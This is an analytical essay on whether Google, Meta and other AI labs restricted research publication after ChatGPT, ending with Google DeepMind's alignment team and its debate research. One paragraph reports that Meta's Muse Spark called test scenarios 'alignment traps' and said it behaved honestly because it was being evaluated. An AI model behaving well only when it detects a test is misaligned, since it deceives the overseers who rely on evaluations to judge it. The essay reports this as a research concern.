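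Outsiders could run the Llama 4 models and see that they performed worse than Meta's test results had suggested, but running them could not settle the accusation about the training data. Researchers criticised the release for its lack of transparency even though Meta had published the weights.

Then Meta stopped releasing the weights of its best model too. On 8 April 2026 it launched Muse Spark, the first model from Meta Superintelligence Labs, on its website and in its app, with a private preview for selected developers. The model scored 52 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, compared with 18 for the better of the two Llama 4 models, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Muse Spark is its first frontier model*. Wang said Meta planned to open later versions.

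Meta did describe some of its methods. It said it had rebuilt its pretraining system over nine months and could now match Llama 4 with less than a tenth of the computing power. It also said it had penalised long reasoning during training. The model at first improved by reasoning for longer, then learned to solve problems with much shorter reasoning, which Meta called "thought compression". A competitor could learn something from these descriptions but would still have to work out most of the details.

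In July 2026, Fortune (2026) described Meta as having turned away from its commitment to open-source models. On 15 October, Meta released the weights of Muse Spark Open. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) reports that the network has 816 billion parameters, of which 42 billion, or about 5%, are active at a time. The model is still small enough to run on two powerful Apple desktop computers.

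| | Muse Spark, April 2026 | Muse Spark Open, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Private | Available to download |
| Methods | A general account of pretraining, reinforcement learning and shorter reasoning | The size of the network and ways to run it faster, but little about how Meta trained it |
| Training data | More than 1,000 doctors helped to prepare health data | No description in the announcement |
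| Terms of use | Meta's website and app, and a private preview for some developers | A Meta licence that lets many developers use it free, with limits on commercial use |
| Safety results | Early findings, with a full report to follow | A model card with detailed results, and a full report to follow |

Meta explained more about its training methods when it launched the closed model, Muse Spark, than when it announced Muse Spark Open. Some of the earlier explanation probably applies to both, since Meta calls Muse Spark Open the open-weight version of Muse Spark. Meta did not disclose the main source of training data in either announcement.

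A company can have good reasons to give away a model's weights but keep its methods secret. Competitors who download the weights get a model that Meta may replace within months, but if they learned how Meta trained it, they could improve all their own later models. Free weights also bring people to Meta's tools. For Muse Spark Open, Meta recommended customising the model with PyTorch, which FAIR created. Meta also sells access to Muse models through its own service, which may be why the licence limits commercial use.

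The weights are still valuable to researchers, including those who study safety. According to The Decoder, Muse Spark often identified scenarios in tests of the April model as "alignment traps" and said it was behaving honestly because it was being evaluated. If a model behaves well because it has noticed a test, the result is weak evidence of how it will behave elsewhere. Outsiders with only chatbot access can ask the model about this, but with the weights of Muse Spark Open they can look for the same behaviour inside the network and try to change it.

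This is weak evidence about FAIR. The lab built the first two Llama models, but other teams took over the later ones. Meta could also release every Muse model openly without giving FAIR's researchers more freedom to publish.

### FAIR in 2026

Fergus still leads FAIR's longer-term research, according to a 2026 profile of the lab by AI Engineer. The lab continues to share papers, code, models and demos. It also still works on world models, as does LeCun's company. FAIR's V-JEPA 2 system learns from video to predict what will happen next. An extended version, trained on a limited amount of robot data, can plan physical actions, and researchers have used it to make robot arms pick up and place objects without training them for that task.

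People outside Meta also still use the lab's earlier work. Alta Daily, a fashion app, uses FAIR's Segment Anything model to cut clothes out of photographs, and Meta reported in 2026 that the app had processed more than 20 million images. In July Meta's *Reimagining Independence* described how the University of Pittsburgh uses Segment Anything and DINO, another Meta vision model, in robots that assist people. This is a benefit of open research, but it comes from models that Meta has already released and would continue for some time even if the lab published nothing new.

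FAIR's head has also published new research. ML Anthology's *Fergus, Rob* lists two ICLR 2026 papers that he co-authored. *Cambrian-S*, written with LeCun and others, is about how models understand space in video. The other is about a common form of reinforcement learning that, according to the paper's title, "Is Designed to Mode Collapse", meaning that it pushes a model towards a narrow range of outputs. This is close to Meta's commercial work, because the company used reinforcement learning to train Muse Spark and said it had not made the model's reasoning less varied. The paper may not apply to Meta's version of the method, but if Meta had wanted to keep everything relevant to its products secret, it would have had reason to block publication.

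Two papers are too few to show how strict the new review is. Researchers who work with universities may also publish papers that are not mainly their company's work. Conference papers often describe work from the year before, so some of this research probably began before Meta imposed the review and cut FAIR's staff.

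## Did the labs publish less?

Google and Meta both made it harder for their researchers to publish, but the accounts of their rules don't show how many papers went unpublished as a result. The most direct check would be to compare each lab's paper count before and after 2022, but there seems to be no published count that tracks Google, DeepMind and Meta separately beyond that year. The closest available studies count papers by all companies together or score what each company discloses about its main model. They suggest that companies kept publishing plenty of research after ChatGPT's release but disclosed less about their most advanced models.

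### Papers by companies as a group

Companies' role in AI research grew for two decades before ChatGPT. Ahmed and Wahed (2020), in *The De-democratization of AI*, studied 171,394 papers from 57 computer science conferences and found that large technology firms in particular had become more active at the main AI conferences since 2012, when deep learning took off. In a later Science article with Neil Thompson, introduced in MIT IDE's *The Growing Influence of Industry in AI Research*, they reported that the share of papers at leading AI conferences with at least one industry co-author rose from 22% in 2000 to 38% in 2020.

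Industry's share of papers later began to fall, but the date of the peak depends on what the researchers counted. In *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research*, Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues (2026) used a language model to analyse 56,800 papers from five leading conferences between 2014 and 2024. They counted papers with at least one company-affiliated author, and found that industry's share peaked between 2018 and 2021 and then fell. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) counts funding instead of authorship, and reports that the share fell from 11% of papers in 2020 to 9% in 2022. In language processing, the research area closest to chatbots, the share of papers with an industry author peaked at 36% in 2022, according to *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024* (2025).

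The first two declines began before ChatGPT, so Google's 2023 restrictions can't have started them. Tighter rules are a more plausible explanation for the decline in language processing, which began just as language research became commercially valuable. But universities were also moving into the subject quickly. *Analyzing 16,193 LLM Papers for Fun and Profits* (2025) ranks Google first or second by number of papers on large language models from 2019 to 2023. By 2024, Tsinghua, Zhejiang and other Asian universities led the ranking, but Google could have lost its place without writing fewer papers.

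A group's share of preprints can fall while its output grows. *Structural shifts in institutional participation and collaboration* (2026) sorts AI papers on arXiv by their authors' employers. Some employers were unknown, so the study divides those papers among the groups in proportion to the classified ones.

| Authors | 2021 to 2022 | 2022 to 2023 | Both years together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Academia | +18.6% | +55.8% | +85% |
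| Academia and industry together | +19.6% | +34.8% | +61% |
| Industry only | +11.9% | +25.8% | +41% |

Companies posted about 40% more preprints of their own in 2023 than in 2021, even though ChatGPT had appeared in 2022 and Dean reportedly told his staff in 2023 to hold papers back. Their share of preprints fell because academia's output grew twice as fast. The increase is good evidence against a general retreat from publishing by companies, but weak evidence about Google or Meta, since start-ups and Chinese firms could account for it.

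The results also depend on the rule for assigning papers to companies. In the language-processing study, 27.65% of papers had at least one industry author, but only 2.68% had industry authors alone. About nine in ten "industry" papers therefore also had an author from elsewhere, usually a university, and a researcher could report industry's share as more than a quarter or less than 3% from the same data. *Investigating Industry–Academia Collaboration in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that growth in joint papers at leading conferences seemed to slow in 2022 and 2023 after a surge around 2020. If companies cut back on university partnerships, a count of papers with any industry author would fall even if their own researchers wrote as much as before.

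### What is known about Google and Meta

Google (2025) says Google Research and Google DeepMind together had over 175 papers accepted at NeurIPS that year. The conference accepted 5,290 of 21,575 submissions, according to NeurIPS (2025), so Google's share was about 3.3% if both figures cover the same kinds of paper. This count from one conference in one year makes Google's claim to publish hundreds of papers a year quite believable, but a matching figure for 2021 or 2022 would be needed to tell whether its output rose or fell.

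Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* gives figures for each company, but it counts models rather than papers. It uses a list of "notable" models that the research organisation Epoch AI compiles by hand, using criteria such as record performance or many citations. The list credits DeepMind's work to Google, so the 2023 merger does not affect Google's totals. Google produced 12 notable models in 2025 and Meta produced 3. From 2014 to 2024, Google averaged about 16 a year and Meta between 7 and 8.

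Both companies were therefore below their earlier averages, Meta by a long way. But Epoch keeps adding older models to the list, so the count for 2025 may still rise. Large models have also become much more expensive, and a company that puts most of its computing power into one family of models will produce fewer separate ones. Meta's low count is consistent with its bad year with Llama 4, and is weak evidence of whether FAIR's researchers were free to publish.

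### How a total can mislead

Suppose a lab writes 300 papers a year, 60 of them about frontier models (the most capable models of their time). The lab then withholds 40 of those 60.

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers on frontier models | 60 | 20 | −67% |
| All other papers | 240 | 240 | 0% |
| Total | 300 | 260 | −13% |

The total alone would show a small decline, which could easily be a bad year, and the lab could hide even that by publishing 40 more papers on fusion or robotics. This is roughly the pattern to expect at Google DeepMind, because the rules that scientists described there applied mainly to "strategic" papers about generative AI.

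Ordinary conference papers have become more open with their code, while the most important models have become less so. Coakley and colleagues found that the share of experimental papers with open code rose from 13% in 2014 to 69% in 2024. According to Stanford HAI, developers released 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025 without their training code and made it open source for only 4. In 2020 these two groups of models had been about equal in size. An average over the whole field would mostly reflect the ordinary papers.

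Even a careful count of papers could go wrong in several other ways.

A lab's share of conference papers can fall even if it publishes as many as before, because the conferences have grown. The five conferences that Coakley and colleagues studied published 1,206 papers in 2014 and 12,026 in 2024, so a lab with 60 papers in both years would have gone from 5% of the total to 0.5%.

The merger of Google Brain and DeepMind changed the affiliations that authors list on their papers. Suppose Brain had authors on 200 papers a year and DeepMind on 150, with 30 papers in common. The two counts add up to 350, but they include the shared papers twice. After the merger, the same work would appear as 320 papers from Google DeepMind, an apparent fall of 9%. Comparing the old DeepMind with the new unit would instead show output more than doubling. Google moved more teams out of Google Research in 2024,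 so the safest comparison is between Google as a whole in each year.

Individual researchers can also have two affiliations. Praas, Spanz and colleagues (2025), in *From Beijing to San Francisco*, analysed every paper accepted at NeurIPS 2025 and noted that many leading authors combine a university post with a job at a large AI lab. They counted each distinct affiliation on a paper, so a paper LeCun wrote while at FAIR could count once for Meta and once for New York University.

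Departures reduce output even if the publication rules stay the same. If 1,000 researchers write 300 papers a year and the company cuts 200 researchers, the remaining 800 would write 240 papers at the same rate. That is a fall of 20%, more than the lab in the first example lost by withholding papers. FAIR lost staff and acquired a new review of its papers in the same autumn, so a drop in its output in 2026 could come from either. Hiring raises output and could hide many refusals to let papers be published.

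Finally, research takes time to reach print. The papers at NeurIPS in late 2022 had passed review before ChatGPT appeared, so the first NeurIPS that could show the effect of Google's 2023 instruction was at the end of that year. An embargo adds further delay. Suppose the lab finishes its 60 frontier papers at a steady rate of 5 a month and introduces a six-month embargo on 1 January. Only the papers finished from January to June come out that year, so the count drops to 30. The next year it returns to 60, because the lab publishes the papers it finished from the previous July through June. Counting papers over several years could therefore help distinguish delay from refusal, because an embargo causes a single dip but refusals lower the number every year.

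### How much the companies disclose about their models

The Foundation Model Transparency Index measures how much companies disclose about their foundation models, which paper counts don't measure. A foundation model is a large model, such as Gemini or Llama, that people can adapt to many tasks. Since 2023, researchers at Stanford and other universities have scored companies on 100 yes-or-no questions about their main model. The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), has 34 questions about what went into building the model, including data and computing power, 30 about the model itself and its risks, and 36 about how people use it and how the company monitors that use. A company gets one point for each question it answers in enough detail.

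| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 40 | 47 | 41 |
| Meta | 54 | 60 | 31 |
| Average of all companies scored | 37 | 58 | 41 |

Meta had the highest score of any company in 2023. By 2025 it had the lowest of the six companies scored every year. Google's 2025 score was almost the same as its 2023 score.

The 2024 and 2025 scores come from different tests. Only 9 of the 100 questions stayed the same, 55 were new, and the researchers made several others stricter. They also scored a different set of companies. The harder questions must account for some of Meta's 29-point fall, and might account for all of Google's 6-point fall. However, IBM's score rose from 64 to 95, so a company that wanted to do well on the new test still could.

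Meta also disclosed less about Llama 4 than about earlier models. Its technical report on Llama 2 listed the kinds of harmful request the model should handle carefully, such as those involving crime or unqualified medical advice. It released no technical report for Llama 4 and made no similar disclosure. Meta had earlier said how many chips it used for training, but for Llama 4 it gave only the type of chip and the total hours of use. These comparisons do not depend on the changed questions, and they make me fairly confident that Meta became less open about its main model.

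The best example from Google is the technical report and model card (a summary of a model's properties and tests) for Gemini 2.5. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) reports that the company released them late and that British lawmakers questioned whether it had kept its public commitments. Google also told the Index's researchers that it did not publicly disclose the information for 30 of the 100 questions. It said that exact numbers on computing power "could give competitors an idea of our proprietary approach". This concern about competitors is the p × L side of the earlier inequality, although Google also mentioned the risk that bad actors could use the details.

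Google and Meta answered the researchers' questions, but only 30% of the companies contacted agreed to submit a report in 2025, down from 74% the year before, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025).

Releasing weights directly earns a company only one point, which is partly why Meta could score so low with a model that anyone could download. Meta met three of the four requirements on basic facts about the model, while Google met none. But Meta scored nothing for explaining the measures it had taken to make Llama 4 safer. Neither company released the code that outsiders would need to train its model.

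The Index is also better evidence about model-builders than about research labs. A product group at Meta built Llama 4, so Meta was not suppressing a FAIR paper when it released the model without a technical report. The distinction matters less at Google, because Google DeepMind both does research and builds models.

### The count that would settle it

The existing figures show that companies kept publishing after ChatGPT, and that Meta disclosed less about its main model in 2025 than it had before. They don't show whether Google or Meta published fewer papers per researcher, or whether publishing on frontier research fell while publishing on other subjects held steady.

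To find out whether the labs published less, someone would need to collect every paper by Google and Meta researchers at NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR from about 2018 onwards, along with their preprints. They would count each paper once per company, whatever the lab was called that year. They would then sort the papers by subject, ideally without seeing who wrote them, and divide the totals by the number of research staff. They would also need the same figures for a few universities to see whether any change was limited to the companies.

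Most of this is feasible. Praas and colleagues took their NeurIPS data from OpenReview, a public website that conferences use to handle submissions. The number of research staff would be the hardest to get, since Google and Meta don't regularly publish it for their labs. If the number of papers per researcher fell sharply after 2023 for frontier models but not for robotics or biology, that would be strong evidence that the new rules had kept research from the public. An exact count of refused papers would still have to come from the companies' own records.

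## Why did the labs change?

Google and Meta tied their researchers more closely to products and limited what they could publish. These changes may have different causes. A shortage of chips, for example, is a good reason to merge two teams but not to keep a paper secret.

There are six main explanations, and each would lead us to expect a somewhat different pattern of events.

| Explanation | What we would expect to see |
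|---|---|
| Rivals profited from published work | Companies restrict the papers a competitor could use, and start when a serious competitor appears |
| Training became very expensive | Companies merge teams that need the same chips |
| Investors and executives wanted revenue | Labs that lose money come under pressure first, even without a new competitor |
| Companies feared misuse | Companies restrict dangerous work whether or not it is worth money, and weights more than papers |
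| The labs had failed to turn research into products | Companies change how they launch products, and labs with successful products keep their freedom |
| Senior staff left for better offers | The departures come before the changes |

### What changed before November 2022?

Some of the pressure on the labs predated ChatGPT. According to Axios' *How Google DeepMind is winning the AI financing race* (2026), the writer Sebastian Mallaby reports that Hassabis and Suleyman recruited the investor Reid Hoffman to pledge $1 billion to make DeepMind independent. Lawyers and bankers spent three years pressing Google to let the lab separate.

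Hoffman's $1 billion would not have lasted long. DeepMind made its sales largely to its owner, and without them it would have needed about £740 million a year at its 2019 level of spending, which is most of the $1 billion. Google therefore had the power to change DeepMind well before ChatGPT gave it a strong reason to.

Google was also working on chatbot products before ChatGPT. Elizabeth Reid, its vice president of search, said the company had held internal demonstrations of search with generative AI since early 2022, according to Fox Business. Blake Lemoine, a former Google engineer, said Google had considered releasing a version of LaMDA in May 2022, but dropped the idea after his claim that the program was sentient caused controversy inside the company. Lemoine is not a neutral source because Google had fired him, but Reid's account also suggests that Google had begun moving towards a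 product.

At Meta, FAIR had moved into Reality Labs by 2022. The shift towards products had therefore begun at both companies, if slowly.

The restrictions on papers started later. Google had objected to individual papers, such as Gebru's, but its first known general instruction to withhold research came in February 2023, less than three months after ChatGPT appeared. OpenAI released GPT-4 with very little technical detail a month later, so Google was not copying OpenAI's secrecy.

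ChatGPT was probably the trigger, but it changed several things at once. It gave Google a serious competitor, made investors worry, and showed that people would use a chatbot even if it made mistakes. We can't tell from the dates alone which of these mattered most.

### Did Google fear competitors or misuse?

Under a 2023 rule, Google researchers could publish a result only after the company had had a chance to use it in a product. Fox Business reported in *Google, OpenAI to restrict public AI research releases as competition heats up* that Google adopted the rule partly out of concern that its own papers had helped OpenAI develop ChatGPT.

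That condition makes little sense as protection against misuse, because a dangerous method does not become safer when Google adds it to a product. But it does give Google a head start over competitors. The embargo reported in 2025 also fits a competitive motive, since it applied to generative AI, where Google's competitors were strongest. Some scientists also accused the lab of holding back studies that made Gemini look weak, which fear of misuse can't explain.

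Competitors had been building on the transformer for years before Google tightened its publication rules, but this did Google little harm until OpenAI built ChatGPT, which people might use instead of Google's search engine.

### OpenAI's reasons for secrecy, from GPT-2 to GPT-4

OpenAI also restricted its models, first mainly because of misuse and later for competitive reasons as well.

OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019, almost four years before ChatGPT. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) describes how OpenAI released four versions, from smallest to largest. The smallest, with 124 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), came out immediately, and the largest, with 1.5 billion, came out nine months later. OpenAI feared misuse that included fake news and emails impersonating other people.

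While OpenAI delayed the release of the full GPT-2 model, it worked with four outside research organisations and monitored online forums for signs of misuse. It found people discussing misuse but little evidence that they had the skills to carry it out. Meanwhile, students at two universities independently rebuilt GPT-2. Solaiman and colleagues concluded that keeping the model secret was no longer a workable protection, because determined people could replicate it.

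OpenAI looked for harm, found little and lifted the restriction, as a company mainly worried about misuse might do. A company protecting a trade secret would have had no reason to give it up. The monitoring could still have missed a lot, because governments and sophisticated criminals are hard to observe, as the researchers acknowledged.

OpenAI disclosed much less about GPT-4 in March 2023. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* withheld the model's size and detailed design, the hardware and computing power used to train it, and how OpenAI had assembled the training data. It cited both competition and safety as reasons.

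The report does include one substantial technical result. OpenAI had predicted GPT-4's performance from much smaller models, using the formula

L(C) = aC^b + c

L measures how badly a model predicts text, C is the computing power used to train it, and a, b and c are numbers that OpenAI estimated from the smaller models. A developer who can make this prediction knows roughly what a large training run will achieve before paying for it. The prediction was very accurate, but the graph that shows this sets GPT-4's computing power to 1, so readers can see that the method worked without learning how much computing power OpenAI used.

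Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, told Kahn (2023), in *With GPT-4, OpenAI’s chief scientist says the company has ‘a recipe’*, that the company was secretive about GPT-4 primarily because "it is simply a competitive environment". He expected safety to become an important reason as models grew more capable. His answer is fairly strong evidence of OpenAI's motive in the case of GPT-4, because safety would have been a more flattering explanation.

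But Sutskever also told The Verge that OpenAI had been "wrong" to share its research so widely, because general AI would eventually be too powerful to give away. He could have believed this and still wanted to protect a product. By then OpenAI was selling access to GPT-4, and competitors wanted to build something similar.

There may also have been a legal motive. Fox Business notes that companies could face liability if they trained their models on copyrighted material. This would be a reason to say little about training data, but it doesn't explain why OpenAI also kept the model's size secret.

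### Why did Meta give away weights while Google held back papers?

In February 2023, the same month Dean reportedly told Google's researchers to hold back papers, Meta published its paper on Llama. Both companies competed with OpenAI and had investors who wanted them to succeed in AI, so neither pressure alone explains the difference.

Fear of misuse doesn't explain it well either. Weights are generally easier to misuse than a paper, and a company can't recall them once people have copied them. It may not control when people get them. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) describes how Stability AI planned to offer its image generator, Stable Diffusion, online before releasing the weights, but someone leaked them after 12 days. Meta may have judged the danger differently from Google, but we would still need to explain why.

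The companies' businesses explain the change better. A chatbot threatened Google's search advertising, but a free language model did not obviously threaten Meta's social networks. Meta also had little lead in AI to protect and could use Llama to attract researchers and attention.

This also helps explain why Meta later kept a model private. Muse Spark, launched in April 2026, was much closer to the best models than Llama 4 had been, so Meta had more to lose by giving away the weights.

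By September, Meta had released Muse Spark 1.3, its most capable model yet. Constantin (2026), in *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*, reported that Meta still planned to publish the weights of version 1.2 but had not decided about 1.3. Six weeks later, Meta released the weights of Muse Spark Open. This pattern is consistent with a strategy of keeping the newest model private and giving away an older one after it has lost some commercial value.

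But safety testing could also delay a release, and Meta published detailed safety results with Muse Spark Open. So we can't tell from the order of the releases whether Meta was waiting for test results or for a better model to sell.

European law may have influenced the decision too. Constantin explains that the EU's AI Act exempts open-source general-purpose models from some requirements, unless they pose a systemic risk. A company may therefore lose this exemption for its most powerful models. This may have made Meta hesitate over 1.3, but there is no direct evidence that it was the deciding reason.

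### DeepSeek kept publishing

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, competes with the American labs but releases far more of its work openly. In April 2026 it released two V4 models under the MIT licence, which lets people use and modify them with very few conditions. In *DeepSeek V4*, Willison (2026) wrote that he thought the larger one was the biggest open-weight model available at the time.

DeepSeek also explained how it built the models. The contrast with GPT-4 is large.

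| | GPT-4, March 2023 | DeepSeek-V4-Pro, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Size | Not disclosed | 1.6 trillion parameters, with 49 billion active at a time |
| Training data | Public and licensed data, amount not disclosed | 33 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) |
| Design | A transformer, with no further details | A modified transformer, with equations for the changes |
| Later training | A mention of training on human feedback | Separate expert models for subjects such as mathematics and coding, then one model that learns from them |
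| Weights | Private | Free to download |

Some of the explanations are detailed enough for a competitor to use. For example, DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a fix for hyper-connections, an existing method that gives a neural network several parallel channels for carrying information between layers. Training with this method often became unstable in networks with many layers.

DeepSeek mixes the channels using a grid of numbers in which nothing is negative and every row and column adds up to 1. Suppose two channels carry the values 10 and 2, and each keeps 70% of its own value and takes 30% of the other's. The new values are 7.6 and 4.4. The total is still 12, and it stays 12 however many times the network repeats the mixing, so the signal is not amplified. The report's procedure for producing these grids involves adjusting the columns and rows 20 times.

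DeepSeek continued to release weights later in 2026, including those of a new Flash model in July. In August it released a new Pro model, at first only as an online service. Willison (2026) initially couldn't confirm whether the weights would follow, but then updated his post, *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813*, to say they had. Releasing weights doesn't necessarily mean that DeepSeek described the newer models' training as fully as V4's.

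DeepSeek is good evidence that competition does not force every AI company to become secretive. But it had less to lose from publishing than Google did, because it had no comparable search business and, by its own estimate, V4-Pro trailed the leading models in reasoning by about three to six months. Like Meta in 2023, it probably also had more to gain from the attention. A better test would come if DeepSeek took the lead and had to decide whether to publish how it had done so.

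### Computing costs, investors and slow launches

The cost of training explains some of the reorganisation. Pichai wanted one team with access to Google's computing power, and FAIR researchers had fought another group for chips. But Google could have shared its chips between two separate labs, as it had before, so the shortage didn't make a merger necessary.

High training costs also make secrecy more valuable. If a new method reduces the computing power needed for training by 20%, a competitor who reads about it saves $200,000 on a $1 million training run, but $200 million on a $1 billion run. Publishing the method therefore helps competitors much more when training runs are expensive. DeepSeek's openness suggests that this doesn't always stop a company from publishing.

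Pressure for revenue is harder to date. A source told Sifted, a publication about European start-ups, that DeepMind's early premise was that "it wouldn't be about making money". But the lab had been profitable since 2020, so losses alone don't explain why Google merged it with Brain in 2023. By then, OpenAI had become a major competitor, on track to make more than $1 billion that year from its language models. Investors had also worried that Google had given up its early lead to companies like OpenAI, according to a Financial Times passage quoted in Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025). Any pressure from them was partly a response to this new competition.

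Google's failure to launch products also contributed to the change. The main obstacle to launches was Google's executives, who had kept LaMDA from the public, rather than its researchers. In 2023 Google introduced new measures to evaluate its work and speed up product launches, which addressed the problem more directly than restricting papers did.

Before leaving Google in 2021, Shazeer is thought to have written an anonymous memo that criticised the company as bureaucratic, slow and too afraid of risk. Merging the labs did not entirely solve these problems. *Defections from Google DeepMind prompt questions about Alphabet’s efforts* (Kahn, 2026) reported similar complaints from current and former employees in June 2026.

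This explanation is even weaker for Meta. Facebook's products had used FAIR's research for years, and the lab had just produced Llama when Meta gave responsibility for later versions to another team.

### Did departures cause the changes?

Some important people left before the labs changed, including Shazeer and De Freitas in 2021, but most of the evidence on departures comes from after 2022.

In the second quarter of 2023, Google DeepMind hired about 12 researchers and engineers for each one who left, according to Zeki Data figures that Nolan reports. By the third quarter of 2026, the ratio was about 2 to 1. This decline followed the merger and the first publication rules, so departures are more likely a result of the changes than their original cause. One former engineer told Nolan that people who had joined a research lab "suddenly" had to build products for Google.

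The ratio can also fall because a company hires fewer people, even if departures don't rise. Many of those who left did not move to more open labs. Over the past year, 14% went to OpenAI, which had withheld even the size of GPT-4, and 25% went to Anthropic. Freedom to publish may not have been the main reason for these moves.

Zeki also describes a net loss of expertise in language models and multimodal systems, because specialists in these areas made up 19.2% of leavers but only 15.6% of people who joined. The lab could still have ended up with more of them. At two arrivals for each departure, 100 leavers would include about 19 specialists and 200 new employees would include about 31, a gain of 12, though specialists' share of the staff might have fallen.

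Departures could still have influenced later decisions. In June 2026, Alphabet's shares fell by more than 5% on the Monday after Shazeer and Jumper announced they were leaving, a drop Kahn attributes to the news. This gave Google a reason to worry about keeping its researchers, but the drop came more than three years after the first restrictions.

### Which causes can the evidence separate?

The evidence indicates that Google adopted its 2023 rule out of fear of competitors rather than fear of misuse, because the rule depended on product use rather than danger. Staff departures are also unlikely to have been the main cause of the first restrictions. The difference between Google and Meta suggests that what each company had to lose mattered more than the general increase in competition over AI.

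Competition is much harder to separate from investors' demands. After ChatGPT's release, Google's executives could have merged Brain and DeepMind and pushed researchers towards Gemini because they feared losing search users, because they wanted to reassure shareholders, or for both reasons. FAIR's move into Reality Labs shows that a company could reorganise research without pressure from ChatGPT, but that was a different kind of change from putting a lab to work on language models.

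OpenAI's two reasons for keeping details of GPT-4 secret, competition and safety, overlap. Details of how to train a powerful model could help both a competitor and someone who wanted to misuse it. Sutskever said in an interview which reason he considered more important at the time, but we can't tell from his answer how OpenAI would have acted if it had only one of them.

Internal records could reveal more about why companies blocked papers. Blocking dangerous papers with no commercial value would be evidence of a separate concern about misuse. If companies mostly blocked harmless papers that would save competitors money, safety would look much less important as a motive.

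### Was less openness justified?

Google had a reasonable business case for publishing less, since giving away another idea like the transformer could have cost it much more than it gained in reputation. Alphabet's defenders told Kahn that the company also had a duty to its shareholders not to risk its profits needlessly. Kahn thinks Google has since survived what looked like a serious threat to its search business. Its response may have worked, or the threat may have been smaller than it seemed.

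There is also a safety case for publishing less. OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2 gave researchers time to study the risks before everyone could use the largest version. More capable models could do more harm, and nobody can withdraw a method once competitors have learned it. A delay could give governments and other companies time to prepare, even if someone else eventually discovers the same method.

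But secrecy also makes it harder to check a company's claims. OpenAI found that a minority of the questions in the exams it gave GPT-4 had appeared in the model's training data. It ran the exams again without those questions and reported the lower of the two scores for each exam. Outsiders could not repeat this check because OpenAI had not released the data. Ben Schmidt, an executive at the software company Nomic AI, complained that OpenAI had disclosed nothing about the contents of the training set in its 98-page paper.

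Secrecy can also slow down research. The head of Iris.ai, an AI start-up, warned that DeepMind's restrictions would stifle innovation, according to The Next Web. Start-ups benefit from free research, so the warning is partly self-interested. But DeepSeek's work on hyper-connections shows a wider benefit of publishing. After another team published this promising method, DeepSeek found a way to make it more stable and published that too. If the first team had kept its method secret, DeepSeek could not have improved it, and the first team would not have got the improvement.

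The case for secrecy is stronger when a company can name a danger and use the delay to investigate it, as OpenAI did with GPT-2. Google's 2023 rule was much harder to justify on safety grounds, even if it made business sense. Google can still use DeepSeek's papers, so it benefits from other companies' openness while keeping more of its own best work private.

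## What happened to safety teams at Google and Meta?

Google's alignment group grew, stayed in Google DeepMind and kept publishing, though it now does more of its work on Gemini. But in September 2026 Google moved the lab's responsibility team, which tests models for misuse and social harms, into the division that handles lobbying. Headline writers often call both groups "safety" teams, so readers can easily mistake news about one for news about the other.

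### Google DeepMind's alignment group

Rohin Shah (2025) writes in *AGI Safety and Alignment Google DeepMind is hiring* that DeepMind has had a team working on the safety of general AI since 2016. By 2024 it had become the AGI Safety and Alignment team, the lab's main group looking for technical ways to reduce the risk that AI causes human extinction or a similarly permanent disaster (existential risk).

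Shah, Farquhar and Dragan (2024), in *AGI Safety and Alignment at Google DeepMind*, reported that the team had grown by 39% in 2023 and by another 37% so far in 2024, nearly doubling in under two years. When a reader asked about its size under the Alignment Forum copy of the post, the reply was that any figure between 30 and 50 people was defensible, depending on where one drew the boundaries. Even at 50 people, the team was a tiny part of the lab. At those growth rates, it would have had between 16 and 26 people at the start of 2023.

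Shah led the team in 2024 with Anca Dragan, Allan Dafoe and Dave Orr. DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg was its executive sponsor. Dragan also ran a wider safety organisation, which included a separate team, Gemini Safety, that trained the current Gemini models to behave safely. By July 2026 Shah was leading the alignment group, according to *We're hiring! (July 2026)* (Farquhar and Shah, 2026).

FAIR's former employees complained that Meta gave them less computing power than it gave its product teams. Shah wrote in 2025 that none of his team's projects was short of computing power. He estimated that a modest percentage increase in staff would help about ten times as much as the same percentage increase in computing power. He was recruiting, so he had a reason to describe the team favourably, but new employees could easily have discovered a false claim about computing power.

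### What the group has worked on

In 2024 one of the group's three main research bets was amplified oversight, meaning methods for helping people judge the work of AI systems that know more than they do. The group mostly studied debate, in which two AI systems argue about a question in front of a weaker judge. Researchers hope that winning will usually be easier for the debater telling the truth.

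The early experiments were discouraging. When the debaters had information that the judge lacked, debate worked significantly worse than giving the judge that information directly. When the judge already had it, weak judges did no better with a debate than without one. Shah and colleagues thought the debaters' arguments were quite good but the models were bad at judging them, so they began training better judges.

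Debate also has a theoretical problem. Suppose a dishonest debater claims that a program is safe and supports this with 100 smaller claims, at least one of which is false. If the claims are complicated enough, the honest opponent may know that the argument is wrong but be unable to find the mistake. The group later published a method called prover-estimator debate, in which the opponent gives each claim a probability instead of choosing one to attack. If the opponent gives each of 100 independent claims a 99% chance of being true, the chance that they are all true is only about 37%. The dishonest debater must then say which probability is unreasonable, but can't because the argument is too confusing even for the debater who made it.

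Another bet was frontier safety, which covers tests for dangerous capabilities and the policy for responding to the results. The group led the writing of this policy, the Frontier Safety Framework, which defines levels of dangerous capability. Google tests whether its models are approaching one of these levels and need stronger safeguards. Critics pointed out that the first version contained no commitments. Shah and colleagues agreed, but said the science was at an early stage and that what mattered was whether Google did the work. That is a reasonable standard, but outsiders can apply it only if Google publishes the results.

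The third bet was interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, which the next part of this section covers.

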